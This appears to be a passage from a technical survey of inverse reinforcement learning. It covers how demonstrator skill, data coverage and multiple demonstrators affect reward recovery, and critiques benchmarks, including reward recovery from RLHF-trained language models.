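A demonstrator who rarely makes mistakes keeps to good routes, so the recordings contain few choices made elsewhere. Suppose that turning left at a junction ends the trip with a reward of 2. Turning right gives no reward and leads to a second junction, where road A gives a reward of 1, road B gives 0, and either road ends the trip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning left is better by $2 - 0.9 = 1.1$. To learn the difference between A and B, a learner has to rely on the trips that reach the second junction.

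| $\beta$ | Trips that reach the second junction | Share of those that take road A | Trips needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 52% | 3,400 |
| 1 | 25% | 73% | 80 |
| 2 | 10% | 88% | 95 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99% | 5,900 |

(The last column assumes that the learner knows $\beta$. Each choice at the second junction then contributes information of $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking A.)

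The demonstrator with $\beta = 5$ hardly ever reaches the second junction, but almost always picks the better road when it does. The one with $\beta = 0.1$ gets there on nearly half its trips, then chooses almost at random. The learner needs the fewest trips from a demonstrator with $\beta$ between these values. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of temperature, $1/\beta$. A high temperature leads the demonstrator to visit more states but makes its choice probabilities more nearly equal.

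### Policy error and transition error

The feasible reward set depends on the demonstrator's policy and on the transition rule, and a learner may have to estimate both. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how errors in these estimates carry over to the reward. They study tasks with $H$ steps and no discounting, and extend a 2021 result by Metelli and colleagues. For every reward $r$ in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains a reward $\hat r$ with

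$$|r_h(s,a) - \hat r_h(s,a)| \;\leq\; A_h(s,a)\,\big|\pi_h(a \mid s) - \hat\pi_h(a \mid s)\big| + \sum_{s'} V_{h+1}(s')\,\big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

Here $h$ is the step, $A$ is the loss from taking action $a$ instead of the best one, and $V$ is the value of the next state. The hats mark the learner's estimates. The first term is the policy error and the second is the transition error. For example, an action might lead to a state worth 10 with probability 0.5 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. If the learner estimates the first probability as 0.4, the transition error is $10 \times (0.5 - 0.4) = 1$.

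Demonstrations reduce the first term more reliably than the second. They show which action the demonstrator takes and where it leads, but not where the rejected actions would have led. Lindner and colleagues give an example with four paths to different objects. A person may prefer the treasure to the carrot and still recommend another path because the treasure is too hard to reach. A learner that doesn't know how hard each path is can't tell this person from one who doesn't care about treasure.

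The simplest remedy is a simulator that the learner can query about any state and action. Lindner and colleagues prove that a learner that spreads its queries evenly needs at most on the order of $H^5 R_{\max}^2 SA/\epsilon^2$ queries, ignoring logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the apprentice's Q-values at the start. This bound is smaller by a factor of $H$ if the reward doesn't change over time.

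The bound is conservative. Its uncertainty about an action's reward starts at the largest possible error and eventually falls with the square root of the number of visits. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 95% confidence, it stays at that starting value until the learner has observed the action about 200 times at a given step. An apprentice that stays in the same environment also doesn't need the reward to be equally accurate in every state. Lindner and colleagues show that an error in one state's reward affects the apprentice's return only to the extent that the apprentice and the best policy differ in how often they visit that state.

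### What do guarantees for recorded data assume?

Most learners have neither a simulator nor the chance to explore. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* analyses a fixed dataset in which some policy $\pi^b$, possibly the demonstrator's own, determines the states, and the learner sees what the demonstrator would do in each of them. Its guarantee concerns one policy at a time, and the data have to cover the states and actions that this policy visits:

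$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h(s,a)}{d^b_h(s,a)} \;\leq\; C^{\star}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and the denominator is the same probability for the data. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $C^{\star}$. Because the formula averages over steps and states, poor coverage of one state at one step has a limited effect. With 100 states and 10 steps, if one ratio is 1,000 and the other 999 are 1, $C^{\star}$ is only about 2. But if the policy takes even one action that the data never contain, the sum is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

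When the data are a deterministic demonstrator's own trajectories, $C^{\star}$ is at most 1, which looks like ideal coverage. The theorem then guarantees that the recovered reward gives nearly the right value to the demonstrator's policy, but not to a policy that goes elsewhere. As described earlier, the algorithm keeps the recovered reward from exceeding the true one. It does so by subtracting a penalty that is larger where there are fewer observations. Tran and colleagues cite *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, for the broader point that partial coverage limits what a learner can identify from recorded data.

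Demonstrations can also miss rare actions. If a demonstrator takes an action once in 10,000 visits to a state, a learner that sees 100 visits has a 99% chance of missing it and may conclude that the demonstrator rejects it. The general theorem therefore assumes that every action the demonstrator uses has a probability of at least $\Delta$, and part of the required number of episodes grows as $1/\Delta$.

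*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a recovery bound for a single normalized reward instead of the whole feasible set. Its normalization fixes the average reward over a reference policy $\mu$, such as always doing nothing, and its coverage conditions compare the data with that policy. They consist of three ratios, each at its worst point:

- how much more probable an action is under $\mu$ than under the demonstrator's policy, written $C_{\mu/\pi}$
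- how much more often $\mu$ would visit a state in the long run than the data do
- how much more often a state follows a recorded step than it would occur under $\mu$ in the long run

Their product is $C_{\text{cov}}$. The error in the recovered reward, as a root mean square over the recorded states and actions, is at most

$$\sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}}\left\{\text{error in }\hat Q + \left(1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\times \text{error in }\log\hat\pi\right\}.$$

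The choice of reference can greatly change the bound. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the last two ratios have their smallest possible value, 1. If the reference is the demonstrator's own policy, the bound multiplies the error in the log-probabilities by 10. If the reference is an action the demonstrator takes half the time, the multiplier is about 19, and if the demonstrator takes it 1% of the time, the multiplier is 910.

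A simulation with 2,500 trajectories shows that a rare reference action can matter in practice too. As the number of available actions rose from 5 to 40, the number of recorded uses of the reference action fell from about 6,400 to 800. An earlier method, DeepPQR, learns one of its key quantities from those uses alone, and its mean squared error rose above 4. The new method uses transitions from every action, and its error stayed below 0.5.

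A very skilled demonstrator is also a problem for this bound. The logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate, so one version of the bound contains the factor $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest probability of any action. This factor is 10 when $p$ is 1% and 100 when $p$ is 0.01%. The bound also averages over recorded states, so a reward can satisfy it and be arbitrary everywhere else.

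### Can other people's demonstrations fill the gaps?

Tran and colleagues try to fill these gaps with data from other demonstrators in the same environment. Each demonstrator has a different reward, so simply pooling the data would mix up their preferences. Their method assumes instead that the demonstrators differ in only a few ways. For demonstrator $i$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0 \mid s)} = W_{i1}\,\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + W_{ik}\,\phi_k(s,a),$$

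where $a_0$ is a fixed reference action. The functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ are the same for everyone, and the $k$ numbers $W_{i1}, \dots, W_{ik}$ describe the individual. A table with one row per demonstrator and one column per state and action then has rank at most $k$, so Tran and colleagues call this a low-rank assumption. The method learns the shared functions and the individual numbers together, then converts each shared function into a reward using the normalization from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*.

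Suppose that $k = 2$ and three commuters choose between express and local trains. At every station all three use, the third commuter's log-odds of taking the express are the average of the other two's. At a station that only the first two use, their log-odds are 2.0 and 0.4, so the method predicts 1.2 for the third, or a 77% chance of taking the express. If only the first commuter had used that station, there would be one equation for two unknown values of $\phi$, and the third commuter's choice could not be predicted. Each state therefore has to be visited by people who differ from one another in all $k$ ways.

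Tran and colleagues tested this condition by deleting data. At selected states, they found the direction of preference best covered by the demonstrators who visited, then deleted more and more observations from the demonstrators who contributed most to it. They deleted the same number of observations from matched control states, regardless of which demonstrators had produced them, and none from placebo states. When they refitted the model, the error in the targeted direction rose steadily with the amount deleted, and the extra error relative to the controls was concentrated in that direction.

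The controls make this test convincing, because a smaller dataset alone would have hurt both groups equally. But the test shows how coverage works within a model that assumes a low rank, and doesn't check whether real people fit that assumption.

A second set of experiments measured reward recovery in three simulated domains. In FourRooms, an agent collects coloured objects in a 19×19 grid of four rooms. In Highway, drivers differ in how they value speed, collisions, distance to the car ahead and lane changes. In RecSim, users click on recommended items until they tire of a topic. For each demonstrator, Tran and colleagues separated the states it had visited from those that only other demonstrators had visited. The table gives the correlation between recovered and true rewards in these unvisited states, with 128 demonstrators.

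| Domain | Decisions per demonstrator | Low-rank method | Separate fits (GenPQR) | Separate fits (IQ-Learn) | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.82 |
| Highway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| FourRooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| FourRooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| RecSim | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| RecSim | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

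(GenPQR is the method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. The clustering method sorts the demonstrators into four groups and learns a reward for each.)

On Highway, a learner fitted separately to each driver's data got the rewards in unvisited states slightly backwards when it had 100 decisions per driver. With 500, it did fairly well, because traffic is random and each driver eventually meets most situations. In RecSim, going from 100 to 500 decisions hardly helped the separate fits, because a user who likes one topic keeps clicking on it, so more recordings contain more of the same states. In a related experiment with fewer demonstrators, the separate fits approached the low-rank method on Highway at 10,000 decisions per demonstrator, but they still trailed it in the other two domains.

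Tran and colleagues also tested the recovered rewards in a changed environment. In RecSim, they made each user's favourite topic less common among the recommendations, which pushed the best behaviour into states the user had rarely visited. For every additional 10 percentage points of time spent in unvisited states, the policies' return, measured as a percentage of the best possible return, fell by 17.6 points with GenPQR and 17.1 points with IQ-Learn. It did not clearly change with the low-rank method (a rise of 2.6 points, 95% interval −3.2 to 8.3).

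The experimenters built all three domains with four hidden dimensions of preference and set $k = 4$. This match favours the method, although planning can raise the rank of the log-probabilities above 4. Setting $k$ too low made the results gradually worse, while setting it too high did little harm. The states that one demonstrator had not visited had all been visited by another, and the method cannot make predictions for states that nobody visited. Tran and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real behaviour.

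### Can several poor demonstrators replace a good one?

The demonstrators in those experiments were skilled but wanted different things. Kim and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which everyone has the same reward and nobody acts optimally. Their method keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator's return is within a declared amount $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

A theorem guarantees that a new demonstrator will rule out more rewards if its declared shortfall is below $\alpha/|Z|$, where $|Z|$ is the number of state–action pairs the earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of its discounted time that the new one spends on other pairs. If the earlier demonstrators covered 500 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, its shortfall must be below 0.0004. This is less strict than it sounds, because the rewards in the theorem add up to 1 over all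 states and actions, so each is tiny. A demonstrator whose shortfall is above the threshold may still rule out more rewards.

Another of their theorems gives a condition under which poor demonstrators can be enough. For every reward that makes the truly optimal behaviour look bad, some demonstrator has to fall further short under that reward than declared, which rules the reward out. No demonstrator has to be close to optimal, but the declared shortfalls have to be close to the real ones. A demonstrator whose shortfall is overstated as a precaution can rule out very little.

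Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different for each demonstrator, so adding demonstrators improved coverage without improving anyone's skill. Each demonstrator gave 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and the results are averages over 20 random maps.

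| Version | Method | Suboptimality with 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and coverage both grow | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Skill and coverage both grow | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Only coverage grows | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Only coverage grows | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When only coverage grew, the maximum-entropy method barely improved. Only one demonstrator in 20 knew about each portal, so in the combined data most demonstrators walked past it. The maximum-entropy method chooses a reward that makes the common behaviour probable, so it learns that walking past portals is desirable. The feasible-set method lets every demonstrator fall short of optimal by up to 0.1, so it can treat their ignorance of a portal as a mistake.

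The suboptimality in the table measures how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best return under the *recovered* reward, so it isn't regret. A constant reward would score a perfect 0, since no behaviour falls short under it. Kim and colleagues guard against this by choosing, from the rewards that remain, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy. But the score alone can't show that an agent trained on the recovered reward would learn to use the portals.

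In the second experiment, five demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling tools, and each knew how to use only one of the five tools. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on these demonstrations to score responses, then measured how often it preferred the optimal response to one with at most one wrong call. A constant reward would score only 50% on this measure. Their method's score rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five, while maximum entropy averaged 32%. More demonstrators also helped in the grid experiment, though the gain from four more was much smaller here.

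### Which demonstration should the learner ask for next?

If the learner can ask for demonstrations, it can request ones for situations that the existing demonstrations don't cover. One approach uses the bound on regret from the section on uncertainty. The learner computes the 0.95 value at risk of its current policy for each possible starting state and asks for a demonstration from the state where the value at risk is highest. Lindner and colleagues note that in 2018 Brown, Cui and Niekum tested queries based on value at risk in several safety-critical environments.

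*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes another approach and maximizes the expected information gain. This is the average amount by which an answer would reduce the learner's uncertainty about some quantity, such as the reward or the apprentice's regret.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a learner can ask a demonstrator who never makes mistakes about one of two forks. At the first fork, left and right are equally likely to be better, by 0.1 either way. At the second, the learner thinks there is a 90% chance that left is better by 5 and a 10% chance that right is better by 5.

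| | First fork | Second fork |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained about the reward | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| 0.95 value at risk of the current choice | 0.1 | 5 |

One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A learner should query the first fork if the goal is to identify the reward, and the second if the goal is to avoid a serious mistake. Measuring information gain about regret counts information only where it affects the apprentice's performance.

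Both calculations assume that the learner can put the demonstrator in any state it chooses. Lindner and colleagues drop this assumption. Their algorithm, AceIRL, must reach a state before it can query the demonstrator there, and it doesn't know the transition rule in advance. In each round, it finds the rewards that are still plausible, computes an exploration policy that targets the states where reducing uncertainty is most useful, and follows that policy for several episodes while recording transitions and the demonstrator's choices. The full version ignores regions that no plausibly optimal policy would visit. In the worst case, it needs about as many samples as a learner with a simulator. The later algorithm in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* explores first and then applies the paper's method for recorded data. In its bound, the number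 of actions replaces $C^{\star}$, and the guarantee covers every policy instead of one.

### When a teacher chooses

A teacher who knows the reward can choose feedback better than a learner can, because the teacher knows which wrong conclusions still need ruling out. Larian and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback this teacher could give: demonstrations, comparisons of two trajectories, corrections of a trajectory, and emergency stops. With five pieces of feedback in a small environment, demonstrations left the smallest volume of possible reward weights and emergency stops the largest. A demonstration rejects every alternative action in each state it passes through, so it implies many inequalities on the weights, while a comparison, correction, or emergency stop implies only one.

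With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest volume, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while an optimal demonstrator never shows which of two bad options is worse.

Their teaching method, HSCOT, also chooses among environments, since even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some weights indistinguishable. It tries to cover a list of inequalities. Suppose environment A reveals inequalities 1, 2 and 3, B reveals 3 and 4, and C reveals 1 and 2. The method picks A first because it reveals the most, then B because it adds the fourth, and leaves out C because it adds nothing new. Within the chosen environments, it looks for feedback that reveals the same inequalities but uses little of the budget. Larian and colleagues report that HSCOT covered more of the inequalities than uniform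 teaching with the same budget, and that the learned rewards had substantially lower regret in environments not used for teaching.

The inequalities assume that the teacher makes no mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The teacher also has to know the weights. A programmer passing a known objective to another system could meet that condition, but someone who uses IRL because they can't write down their objective could not.

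Active queries require less, but someone still has to answer them. A driver in a simulator can start from any traffic situation the learner requests. On a real road, that situation may be dangerous or may never arise, and a doctor can't repeat a past decision with a different patient. With hospital records or taxi routes, the analyst can choose only how to use the existing data.

That choice still matters when there are many demonstrators. Tran and colleagues learned the shared functions $\phi$ from one group, then held them fixed and fitted only the individual numbers for new demonstrators. Increasing the first group from 8 to 128 demonstrators raised the correlation for the new ones in unvisited states by about 0.15. They recommend a first group whose members have plenty of data and differ from one another in every direction the model has to learn.

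## What can small benchmarks show about reward recovery?

Researchers test reward recovery mostly in simulated worlds because they know the true reward there. Many papers use the same few environments, and the entries below describe typical versions.

| Test bed | Size | True reward | Demonstrator | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 9 to about 1,000 squares | One number per square, or a weighted sum of features | A program following the optimal or the Boltzmann policy | Regret, error in the reward, interval coverage |
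| Objectworld | 1,024 squares, each described by its distances to coloured objects | Depends on the distances to two colours | A program that plans with the true reward | Regret, in the same grid and in new ones |
| CartPole | Four numbers for the motion of a cart and the pole on it | 1 for every step until the pole falls | A trained agent | Average return |
| Lunar Lander | Eight numbers for the motion of a spacecraft | Points for a gentle landing on the pad, minus fuel and crashes | A trained agent | Average return, prediction of unseen actions |
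| Simulated robots | Positions, speeds and joint angles | The designer's score for reaching a target or finishing a task | Recorded expert runs | Success rate, correlation with the true reward |
| Atari | Screen images | Points in the game | A trained agent | Game score, prediction of unseen actions |

### What small worlds do well

In a gridworld, a program can compute the best policy for any reward exactly, so failed training can't make a good recovered reward look bad, as it can in a robot simulator or an Atari game.

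Small worlds also allow long sampling runs, which provide a reference posterior for judging faster methods. In an active learning experiment by Bajgar and colleagues, QVIRL, AVRIL and the ValueWalk sampler each chose up to 30 starting states for new demonstrations in random gridworlds. QVIRL's choices worked nearly as well as the sampler's, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests. In Lunar Lander, they had no reference posterior, so they could compare QVIRL only with random requests. QVIRL did clearly better, but this comparison couldn't show how far its choices were from the best possible ones.

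Small worlds are also quick to run, so experimenters can repeat a test many times. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, a comparison of two methods with five runs each can reliably detect only differences above about $1.5\sigma$. With 100 runs each, the threshold falls to about $0.3\sigma$.

### Demonstrators and features that suit the learner

In QVIRL's 100-gridworld test, the demonstrator followed the same Boltzmann model that the learner assumed. The same was true in the Atari experiments, where Bajgar and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning and had it choose its actions by the Boltzmann rule. QVIRL, AVRIL and IQ-Learn all used that rule to predict the agent's actions, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how well any of them would predict a human player. A mismatch between the demonstrator and the assumed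 model can matter a lot, as it did for Brown and Niekum's bound on regret when the demonstrator made random mistakes.

Small benchmarks also usually give the learner the right features. A table with one reward per square can represent any gridworld reward exactly, and Objectworld's list of distances always includes the two that matter. So neither test can produce the error from the park example, where the designer forgot to record shade.

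Atari games can also have this problem, even though the learner receives the raw screen. Most of them display the score, according to the documentation of *seals*, a suite of test environments for reward learning that Gleave, Freire and colleagues released in 2020. A network could therefore learn to recognise a rising score without learning what earns points. Experimenters can check for this by covering the score.

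### Testing in the environment that supplied the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues describe the rewards that LFIRL recovers as transferable, but they trained their new agents in the original environments. They could have used their three mazes of different sizes to test transfer, by recovering a reward in one maze and training an agent on it in another. A reward that only marks the coordinates of the old goal would pass their test, but would fail in a different maze if the goal had moved. Levine and colleagues found a similar weakness in older methods using a highway simulator, where those methods fell far behind GPIRL only on new roads.

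### What the end of an episode gives away

An episode of CartPole ends when the pole falls, which amounts to a reward of 0 forever after. Suppose a learner ignores the demonstrations and returns a reward of 1 for every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, dropping the pole after 20 steps gives a discounted total of 18.2, while balancing it for 500 steps gives 99.3. An agent trained on this reward learns to balance the pole, although the learner has found out nothing about the demonstrator. If the learner had returned −1 for every step, the agent would learn to drop the pole as quickly as possible.

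CartPole's true reward is 1 for every step, so a high return on CartPole is very weak evidence of reward recovery. Correlation and EPIC don't help either, because they compare how two rewards vary. The true reward is constant during an episode, so its correlation with any other reward is undefined.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) described this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a paper on adversarial imitation. In these methods, a classifier estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the demonstrator, and the apprentice's reward is a function of $D$. One common choice is $-\log(1-D)$, which is positive whenever $D$ is between 0 and 1. An untrained classifier that returns 0.5 for everything therefore gives a reward of 0.69 per step, and the apprentice gains by prolonging the episode. Another choice, $\log D$, is always negative and gives the apprentice a reason to end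 the episode early. Either function can appear to work on a task that suits its sign. Kostrikov and colleagues add an explicit state for the time after the episode and learn a reward for it too.

The *seals* suite changes the environments instead. Its version of CartPole runs for a fixed number of steps even if the pole falls, and gives reward only while the pole is up. A constant reward then makes all behaviour equally good, so an agent can't learn to balance from it.

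Some methods are designed to use episode endings. LFIRL, for example, sets its per-state numbers partly by requiring a value of zero after an episode ends. If reaching the goal ends the episode, this gives the learner information about the goal that doesn't come from the demonstrator's choices. Chen and colleagues got worse results without the per-state numbers in every task they tried. But removing them also removes LFIRL's link between successive states, so the experiment doesn't show how much the endings contribute.

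### Few runs and uneven tuning

Chen and colleagues averaged their results over five runs. In one test, they used each recovered reward to classify trajectories of a simulated hand turning a pen as good or bad. Half the trajectories were good, so guessing would score 50%. One of the older methods scored 66% on average, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points. A 95% interval for its true average runs from about 51% to 81%, so the method might be fairly good or barely better than guessing.

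Differences in tuning are harder to see. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a version of QVIRL that estimates the likelihood by random sampling. Its apprentice did worse in early trials, but they say they didn't tune this version extensively because it was so slow, so the gap may reflect the tuning rather than the method.

Small benchmarks can also make a method look better than it will be in practice. Bajgar and colleagues tuned AVRIL's $\lambda$ in the gridworlds against a sampler's posterior. Someone using AVRIL on hospital records can't do that, so they will probably get worse results.

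### Larger settings: routes on real roads

Larger tests avoid some of these problems, but they need something to replace the known true reward. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for road segments from the routes people travelled, on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. They scored the result by route match, the share of trips on which the traveller took the recommended route, and report a relative improvement of 16% to 24%.

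The demonstrators here are people, so nobody could make them follow the learner's model. Route match is also close to what the designers of a navigation service want. But it measures agreement in behaviour, so two rewards that lead to the same route get the same score. For the driver on the riverside road, a reward based on travel time would score the same as one based on noise.

### Larger settings: language models

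With language models, experimenters can test reward recovery at a larger scale and still know the true reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. An experimenter who knows the reward model can try to recover it using only the language model's responses, then compare the result with the original.

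Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, did this for five reward models. They used about 50,000 prompts. For each one, they collected one response from the trained model and four from the baseline model, the version before RLHF. A network then learned to assign a reward $R$ to each response so that the formula

$$P(\text{response } i \text{ came from the trained model}) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

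picked out the right one of the five. The formula follows from the assumption that RLHF multiplies the baseline probability of each response by $e^{R/\beta}$ and then rescales, where $\beta$ is here the weight on the penalty. If training makes one response three times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by $\beta \ln 6$, or about $1.8\beta$. The network learns rewards already divided by $\beta$, which doesn't affect a correlation.

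The Spearman correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in the table of results it is the maximum.) Beigi and colleagues also retrained the baseline model on each recovered reward. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the new models won 46% to 49% of the time against the originals, where 50% would mean the judge had no preference. Across all five cases, the higher the correlation, the smaller the new model's loss of true reward.

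A score of this kind still depends on how one combines prompts. Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt. Suppose two responses to one prompt have true rewards of 1 and 2, and two responses to another have 3 and 4. The recovered rewards might be 5 and 6 for the first pair and 0 and 1 for the second. Both pairs are in the right order, but the Spearman correlation over all four responses is −0.6. Beigi and colleagues don't say whether they computed their correlations within prompts or across them. If they computed them across prompts, the high values depend partly on how the network happened to set the constants.

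The trained model's responses count as demonstrations. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the demonstrator is a program. The baseline responses show how likely each response was before RLHF. They aren't demonstrations of the hidden reward, because the baseline model never trained on it.

But this problem is easier than most IRL problems. Nothing follows the response, so the learner doesn't have to plan, and potential shaping, which requires a next state, can't make the reward ambiguous. The demonstrator also roughly fits the learner's assumptions, because the assumed formula describes a model that has fully optimised the RLHF objective. The results are good evidence that the method can reverse this kind of training, but they provide little evidence about whether it can recover a person's goals from a sequence of decisions.

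### Learning from the hardest pairs

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) worked with smaller language models trained with RLHF to write less toxic text. The true reward was a toxicity classifier. The data were 20,000 pairs of outputs, each with one from before training and one from after. The learner assumes that the later output has the higher reward. Nobody judged the pairs, so they are one-step demonstrations paired with baseline outputs rather than human comparisons.

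The method, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. It can also use toxicity labels to find outputs that the reward scores incorrectly. Patel and colleagues added both versions to a maximum-margin and a maximum-entropy method. In the table below, AUC is the probability that the reward scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A lower STARC distance is better.

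| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.71 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.904 | 0.67 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.909 | 0.63 |
| Maximum margin, failures from close scores | 0.898 | 0.85 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from close scores | 0.922 | 0.82 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the lowest STARC error, but in their table it has the highest. Only the versions with labels came closer to the true reward than the ordinary methods did, and those labels give the learner information about the true reward that isn't in the demonstrations. The version without labels was the best classifier and still had a worse reward distance, so a paper that reported only classification would have hidden the problem. (The paper also defines the distance in two different ways,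 in the main text and in the appendix.)

According to a theorem in the paper, treating failures more strictly shrinks the set of feasible rewards. For the maximum-margin method, this follows from requiring a larger gap on the difficult pairs. But if a reward meets the ordinary requirement on every pair, a large enough multiple of it also meets the stricter one. So unless something limits the size of the rewards, the stricter requirement excludes only rewards that are too small in scale, and every pattern of preferences that was feasible before remains feasible. Even a set that allows fewer patterns may exclude the true reward if the learner treats noisy pairs as mistakes to correct.

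The recovered rewards were still useful for training. When Patel and colleagues trained a model on a failure-aware reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward. These figures come from a different language model than the distances in the table, so the toxicity rates can't be matched to the distances.

Coverage mattered here too. When few pairs contrasted a toxic output with a non-toxic one, every method recovered the reward less well, and the failure-aware method could do worse than the ordinary ones. Pairs of harmless outputs reveal little about how the model's reward function treats toxicity, however many the dataset contains.

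### A test that would answer these limits

Most of these limits come from how experimenters set up small worlds, which are easy to change. A better test could give the same true reward to several simulated demonstrators: one that follows the learner's model, one that slips at random regardless of how much reward the mistake loses, and one that plans only a few steps ahead. The first would check the computation, and the loss of accuracy with the other two would measure the error caused by wrongly assuming that the demonstrator follows the model.

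The experimenters could then vary the features and the coverage separately. The learner might receive only the relevant features, the relevant features plus many irrelevant ones, or a list missing one relevant feature. The demonstrations might all begin in one place, begin in random places, or include situations chosen to separate features that usually occur together. The number of recorded choices should stay the same throughout, so that the experimenters don't mistake an effect of quantity for an effect of coverage.

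Episodes should have a fixed length, and the comparison should include a constant reward and the mean of the prior, neither of which uses the demonstrations. If either performs well, its success comes from the environment or the prior.

Experimenters should then test each recovered reward in the original world and in copies with different dynamics, such as a blocked doorway or a slippery floor, and report both regret and a reward distance each time. A small regret with a large distance suggests errors in options that the apprentice doesn't use, as with estimate B. If the regret is large but the distance is small, the data used to compute the distance may hardly cover the error, as with Mirage on expert data. All methods should run in the same worlds, after equal tuning in other worlds.

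Three demonstrators, three feature lists and three kinds of coverage make 27 conditions. With 50 random worlds in each, a method has to solve 1,350 problems. At ValueWalk's speed in a world of 144 squares, drawing a thousand effective samples for each problem would take about 12 days on one machine. LFIRL took nearly two hours per run on the simulated kitchen, so the same design there would take about 15 weeks, not counting the time to train agents on the recovered rewards. Larger environments are therefore practical for testing only a few of the conditions, and the small worlds can show which ones reduce the accuracy of reward recovery most.

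Those larger tests should include human demonstrators. Experimenters can give them tasks with known rewards, such as a game that pays them for points. For language models, experimenters can use a known reward model but stop training early or use a different training algorithm, so that the learner's formula no longer describes the demonstrator.
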